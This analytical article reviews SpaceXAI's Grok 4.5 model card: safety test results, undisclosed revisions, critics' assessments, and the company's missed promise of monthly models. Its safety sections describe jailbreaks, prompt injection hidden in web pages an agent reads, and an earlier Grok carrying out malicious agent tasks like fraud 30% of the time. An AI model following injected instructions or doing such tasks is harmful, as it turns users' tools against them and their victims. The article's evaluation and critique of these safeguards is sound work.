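A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. Oddly, Grok answered fewer harmful requests with a jailbreak than without one. The two tests presumably use different requests, so the figures can't show how much a jailbreak weakens the safeguards. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) later reported a 1.5% failure rate for Grok 4.5 on StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak test.

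Low rates also give less protection against someone who keeps trying. If every attempt had an independent 0.73% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 52% (1 − 0.9927¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, because a safeguard that stops one version of a request will often stop the next. Still, the risk from repeated attempts is why developers monitor users as well as testing the model.

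Another limit of the weapons results is that SpaceXAI measured them with all of its safeguards switched on. The company writes only that Grok 4.5 "may be augmented" with filters, and its card for Grok 4.6 says that the filters run on some of its products. Customers who build their own software on the model may therefore have fewer safeguards than the tested version had.

A model could get a perfect score on most of these tests by refusing everything. SpaceXAI says it included harmless requests to guard against this, but the cybersecurity test is the only one for which it publishes the share of harmless requests Grok refused.

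The largest gap in the card is in its safety tests for agents. In April, xAI tested whether Grok 4.20 would carry out openly malicious jobs, such as fraud, when it had tools. It did so 30% of the time without a jailbreak, although it refused almost every harmful request in ordinary chat. xAI also tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, and the attacks succeeded 33% of the time. SpaceXAI reports no result on either test for Grok 4.5, which it sells mainly as an agent. The card's jailbreak test covers attacks in the user's message or the system prompt, but a coding agent also reads files and web pages written by strangers.

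### Cybersecurity

SpaceXAI measures Grok 4.5's computer security ability separately from its safeguards. On CyberGym, a public test in which an agent reproduces known software vulnerabilities, the model scored 80.4% without safeguards, which is 3.4 points below Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos 5. The gap may be wider for finding unknown vulnerabilities, which is a different and usually harder task.

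The second test, HackerBench, is internal. It mixes harmless security tasks with harmful and borderline requests that SpaceXAI thinks a model should refuse, and each developer's usual safeguards are active. The chart in the Grok 4.6 card gives results for several models:

| Model | Answered harmful or borderline requests | Refused harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 7.8% | 0.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 22.8% | 0.0% |
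| GPT-5.5 | 25.0% | 1.1% |

Grok did best on both measures. But SpaceXAI wrote the rules for which requests a model should refuse, and it could train Grok to follow them. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own rules, and some of their models' "failures" may be responses to requests they choose to allow, because much security work is useful to both attackers and defenders.

SpaceXAI says Grok's skills are most useful to defenders, who can use them to find and fix weaknesses, but it doesn't compare how much the model helps defenders and attackers. Its policy has become more cautious than this claim suggests. In December 2025, xAI judged its models worse at offensive hacking than a human professional and relied mainly on refusals. In the June policy, SpaceXAI says leading models with agent software can already help attackers meaningfully.

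### Biological knowledge and the thresholds

SpaceXAI describes Grok 4.5's knowledge of biology and chemistry that could be misused as "solid but sub-threshold". It bases this on tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers practical laboratory problems, and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects related to weapons. The earlier card supplies results for Grok 4.20 and for people:

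| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.20 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 65.5% | 54% | 22% |
| WMDP, biology | 90.9% | 91% | 61% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 87.3% | 90% | 43% |

Grok 4.5 scored three times as high as people on VCT and more than 11 points higher than Grok 4.20. xAI warned that the human scores probably underestimate experts working within their own specialities. Answering questions is also easier than doing laboratory work, so a high score doesn't prove that a model could help someone make a weapon.

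It is unclear which threshold the model is meant to fall below. The December version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), sets only two numerical limits. A model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK. Neither limit covers what the model knows, and xAI planned to add thresholds for other tests later.

xAI removed both numbers from the June version. The document still refers to thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins, but gives no values for them. In August, SpaceXAI nevertheless wrote that the framework "defines the capability thresholds" and that Grok 4.6 was below them. The company may have exact limits in an internal document, but unless it publishes them, outsiders can't check the "sub-threshold" conclusion, and a VCT score of 90% could in principle have received the same label.

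Grok 4.5 would probably have met the old limits. It answered 2.1% of the dangerous biology questions and 3.3% of the chemistry questions, both below the 5% limit. This comparison assumes that the questions resemble those in the original test, which xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Grok 4.5's dishonesty rate on MASK is also far below the old limit of one half, though only under the new grading. In December a limit on dishonesty was a condition for release, but SpaceXAI now calls the MASK result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

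SpaceXAI also concludes that the model would give "limited actionable uplift for an already-trained actor", or little practical help to someone with training. But the June framework warns that AI could lower the barrier to entry, which mainly matters for people without training. A better test would give people with little experience a safe laboratory task and let half of them, chosen at random, use the model. The framework lists such studies among the methods xAI may use, but the card doesn't report one.

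### The revision of 20 July

SpaceXAI did not list the changes it made in the revised card. Several of them affect the results on safety and accuracy:

| Entry | 14 July | 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, Opus 4.8 | 0.0% | 78.1% |
| DeepSearchQA, Grok 4.5 | 85.3% | 38.4% |
| DeepSearchQA, Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 40.7% |
| FalseClaimBench, GPT-5.5 | 65% | Left out |
| Safeguards during the WMDP tests | On | Off |

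The first CyberGym chart was misleading because it compared Grok, run without its safeguards, with a model that had refused the task. Opus 4.8 scored zero because, according to SpaceXAI's footnote, Anthropic's models refused to reproduce any vulnerabilities. In the revised chart, SpaceXAI used results from the other developers' own system cards, without safeguards where possible. Adding Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol moved Grok from first place to third. The Grok 4.6 card changes the figures again, to 79.0% for Grok 4.5 and 81.8% for GPT-5.5, which had previously been well behind at 73.7%.

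The revised scores on DeepSearchQA, the web research test, match RelBench's. This was almost certainly a copying error, since SpaceXAI returned to the original figures in August. On the correct figures, Grok leads Opus by half a point instead of trailing by 2.3 points.

GPT-5.5 had the second-best result on FalseClaimBench, and removing it widened Grok's lead over the next model from 19 points to 25. SpaceXAI gave no reason for the removal.

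The change to WMDP is harder to interpret because the scores stayed the same. In the first version, SpaceXAI wrote that it ran the questions with its standard safeguards on. In the second, it wrote that it ran the biology and chemistry tests without safeguards unless otherwise stated. The first description may have been wrong. The difference matters because safeguards could block some questions and make the model seem to know less than it does.

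SpaceXAI was more open about changes to its next model card, for Grok 4.6. When it revised that card on 17 August, it listed the changes and acknowledged that it had corrected the HackerBench, self-harm and MASK results.

### Outside tests and critics

Artificial Analysis independently tested Grok 4.5's factual accuracy, but most of the safety results come from SpaceXAI alone. The test on radiological and nuclear weapons is an exception. The AI data company Scale AI conducted it, according to the SpaceXAI card for Grok 4.6. For Grok 4.20, xAI gave outside evaluators an early version to test its refusals and look for deceptive behaviour. xAI also ran an automated audit for sabotage and other unwanted conduct. The Grok 4.5 card mentions neither an outside safety review before release nor such an audit.

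The harshest general assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. A panel of seven experts gave xAI an F, and the company fell from fourth place to seventh of nine, ahead of DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. It also found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a release decision, which made xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding".

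The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so the grade doesn't cover Grok 4.5 or the new framework. xAI has since written that it will proceed with a model only if the risks are acceptable. That partly answers the criticism about release decisions, but outsiders will find it hard to enforce a rule without published limits. The final decision also depends on the company's "overall judgment", and the framework doesn't identify who makes it.

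The Future of Life Institute also criticised xAI for having no data on whether its models could speed up AI research, which could make later models harder to control. The Grok 4.5 card does include an internal test of 29 AI development tasks, on which Grok scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8. But SpaceXAI presents the result as an advantage of the model and doesn't name a score at which it would add safeguards.

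In the week of the release, Osmani praised the engineering but noted that some users would not adopt Grok over concerns about its safety and ownership. He hoped SpaceXAI would publish its safeguards and how it governs them. In the card, SpaceXAI outlines its safeguards and argues that they are precise enough not to interfere with legitimate work. The card doesn't mention the repository uploads, which cereblab had disclosed two days earlier.

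In August, SpaceXAI reported that outside evaluators had tested Grok 4.6 without restrictions and confirmed the company's own cybersecurity findings. SpaceXAI did not name the evaluators or publish their reports.

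## The promise of a new model every month

In his 28 June post, Musk also promised new models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of 2026, which would make six from July to December. By early December, SpaceXAI had released three language models (Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7), at most two with a new base model.

### Training from scratch and further training

Training from scratch means starting with random parameters and repeating every stage, from pretraining to reinforcement learning (RL). The developer can then change the size of the network or the way it divides text into tokens, both of which are hard to alter later. It is also the best chance to remove bad data, because a developer can't simply delete what a finished model has learned from it.

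Further training skips pretraining, and the new version normally keeps the old one's size and most of its knowledge.

Some methods fall in between. For example, a developer can build a new, larger mixture-of-experts model without training from scratch by copying an existing model's experts and training the copies until they differ.

### How monthly releases could overlap

Grok 4.5 took much longer than a month. If V9's pretraining began soon after its January data cutoff, the whole process took about five months.

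A company can still release a model every month if it starts one every month. In this simplified timeline, each model needs three months of pretraining, one of supplemental training and one of RL:

| Model | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 | Month 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pretraining | Pretraining | Pretraining | Supplemental | RL, release | | |
| B | | Pretraining | Pretraining | Pretraining | Supplemental | RL, release | |
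| C | | | Pretraining | Pretraining | Pretraining | Supplemental | RL, release |

Models D and E would start in months 4 and 5, so from month 5 the company would always have five models in training. This follows from Little's law, a standard result about queues:

L = λ × W

The number of models in progress (L) equals the number released per month (λ) times the number of months each one takes (W). With one release a month and five months per model, L = 1 × 5 = 5.

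Overlapping the runs keeps the processors busy while one model is in a stage that more processors would not speed up much, such as long RL attempts or a private beta. It doesn't reduce the computing required. To finish one model a month, a data centre must do a whole model's worth of training every month, whether it works on five models at once or on one at five times the speed.

xAI may have had enough capacity for this. ITPUB reported in April that the company was training seven models at once. With one release a month, seven models in progress would allow seven months for each, although some of the seven may have been image or video models.

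The drawback is that lessons from one model reach the next ones late. Suppose the developers discover a fault in the pretraining data while testing model A in month 5. They have already started B, C, D and E on the same data. Unless they restart one of those runs, the first model with clean data is F, which comes out in month 10.

### What SpaceXAI released

Grok 4.5 was the July model. It had a new foundation model, but Musk had announced V9 before he made the promise, so it is doubtful whether Grok 4.5 should count towards it.

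Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, 35 days later. It arrived in the month promised but was not trained from scratch. In the model card, SpaceXAI describes it as extending Grok 4.5 and gives the same pretraining cutoff, January 2026.

Grok 4.7 followed 40 days later, on 21 September. It is the only release since Grok 4.5 that may have kept both parts of the promise. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes a "new, larger base model" but does not give its size or use the words "from scratch". The company probably did train it from scratch, but it could have enlarged V9 instead.

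SpaceXAI released no new Grok language model in October or November, so the promise had failed by the end of October, however one counts Grok 4.5. The speech model Grok Voice 3.0, released in October, does not count as that month's model because customers who read Musk's post would have expected successors to Grok 4.5, and the company has not said that it trained the speech model from scratch.

### Earlier estimates and the spring roadmap

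Musk's earlier forecasts were also too optimistic. On 25 May he expected V9 to reach the public in two to three weeks, between 8 and 15 June, and Prokerala also gives mid-June. V9 was released on 8 July, a little over six weeks after he made the estimate. His last forecast, reported by PYMNTS, was off by only a day.

xAI may have kept training because RL was still improving the model, so the delay does not necessarily mean that something had gone wrong.

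The next table compares the outcome with the model sizes and dates in Musk's April plan, as ITPUB reported it. The plan for Grok 5 is from November 2025.

| Model | Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 0.5 trillion parameters | Met: released in April, probably at that size |
| Grok 4.4 | 1 trillion parameters, early May | Apparently dropped |
| Grok 4.5 | 1.5 trillion parameters, three weeks after Grok 4.4 | Size met, release about six weeks late |
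| Grok 5 | 6 trillion parameters, in 2026 | Not released by early December |

Grok 4.7 was not part of this plan, and its size is unknown except that it is larger than Grok 4.6. It could be a smaller step towards Grok 5 or a separate project.

### What was new in Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7

SpaceXAI gave Grok 4.6 longer supplemental training than Grok 4.5. It used an improved optimiser, the method that sets how much each parameter changes during training, and added engineering texts and model-generated material on reasoning and advanced technical subjects. Some of this data was as recent as June 2026.

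Grok 4.5 also helped train its successor. SpaceXAI had it attempt science, programming and office tasks, using several harnesses and effort settings. Model-based checks removed faulty attempts, and the rest became examples for supervised fine-tuning. For reinforcement learning, the company added practice environments for web development, computer-aided design and the low-level code that runs on AI processors.

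Grok 4.7 had a new base and a longer RL run, which included more tasks that take many hours. SpaceXAI also trained it to work in the harness of Grok Bot, the company's AI assistant for office work and conversation. The company built new safeguards, and Grok 4.7 let through 3.3% of risky requests on the company's own HackerBench test. Standard input and output prices stayed the same.

Three tests have results for all three models. Grok 4.6 introduced a higher effort setting called xhigh, so the table separates the two settings:

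| Test | Grok 4.5, high | Grok 4.6, high | Grok 4.6, xhigh | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 (programming) | 54.0% | 65.9% | 67.0% | 71.0% at high |
| EEBench (circuit design) | 50.9% | 53.0% | 60.0% | 64.0% at xhigh |
| Legal Agent Benchmark | 12.9% | 15.8% | Not stated | 19.6% at xhigh |

At the same effort setting, further training of the old base raised the DeepSWE score by 11.9 points. Grok 4.7 scored only another 5.1 points higher, even though it had both a larger base and more reinforcement learning. Gains are often harder to make at higher scores, so this does not prove that the new base wasn't worth building.

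SpaceXAI's launch table makes the EEBench gain look larger than it was. It compares Grok 4.7 at xhigh with Grok 4.6 at high, a difference of 11 points. With both models at xhigh, the difference is 4 points.

The Grok 4.6 card also shows that Grok 4.5 lost its narrow lead over Opus 4.8 on SWE-Marathon, the test of very large software projects. On version 1.1 of the test, SpaceXAI reports 48.8% for Opus 4.8 and 29.4% for Grok 4.5. Abundant AI ran the new evaluations, with each model in its developer's harness.

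The scores on version 1.1 are consistent with 160 attempts per model. If that is right, the standard error of the difference is about 5.3 points, and Opus's lead of 19.4 points is far too large to be due to chance in the individual attempts. Grok 4.6 scored 31.9%, which would be only four more successes than Grok 4.5 had.

Grok 4.6 scored 70.8% on CursorBench 3.2, the highest score in that comparison. This result also needs some caution because Grok 4.6 inherited contamination from Grok 4.5, and SpaceXAI does not mention the contamination beside the score.

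### Grok's ranking since August

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61 on its Intelligence Index, five points above Grok 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 61, Claude Fable 5 scored 62 and Claude Opus 5 scored 63. This tied SpaceXAI with OpenAI, behind only Anthropic.

The five-point gain is a better measure than the seven points implied by the score of 54 that Artificial Analysis gave Grok 4.5 in July. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 also scored two points higher in August than in July, probably because the firm had changed the index or repeated some tests in between.

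A much larger change came later. On Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6* page, the model now scores 31 at xhigh effort, about half its August score. The model didn't get worse; the firm replaced the tests. The index is a weighted average:

Index = Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ

where sᵢ is the score on test i and wᵢ is its weight. Artificial Analysis uses nine tests in version 5.0.1, divided equally by weight among office work, coding, science and general ability. The August index included Terminal-Bench 2.1, on which Grok 4.6 scored 88.4%. The current one includes Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which SpaceXAI reports 20.3% for the same model at high effort. The cost per task also rose, from $0.84 to $4.68.

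Changes in the rating scale can have a similar effect. Grok 4.6's rating on the office-work test GDPval was 1753 in August and 1605 in SpaceXAI's September chart. Only models rated on the same version can be ranked against each other.

In September, SpaceXAI compared Grok 4.7 with two rivals on seven tests. Grok beat GPT-5.6 Sol on five and Claude Fable 5.1 on three. The comparison left out Opus 5, which had led the August index and scored 74.0% on DeepSWE v1.1, three points more than Grok 4.7.

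Grok was weakest against Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where it scored 38.0% and Fable scored 57.9%. This test makes up 10% of the current index, so the gap would account for about two index points. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Fable led by only 21 rating points. The firm divides rating differences by 2,000 and gives the test a weight of 15%, so that lead adds less than 0.2 index points.

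People at the company seem to have been dissatisfied with Grok's position even in August. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* has the words "Grok Is Falling Behind" in its headline, although it is unclear from the headline whether that was Musk's own judgement.

By November, Grok's rivals had released newer models. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, so Grok 4.7 was fourth at best. Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, a faster pace than Musk had promised for Grok, though Google may not have trained each from scratch.
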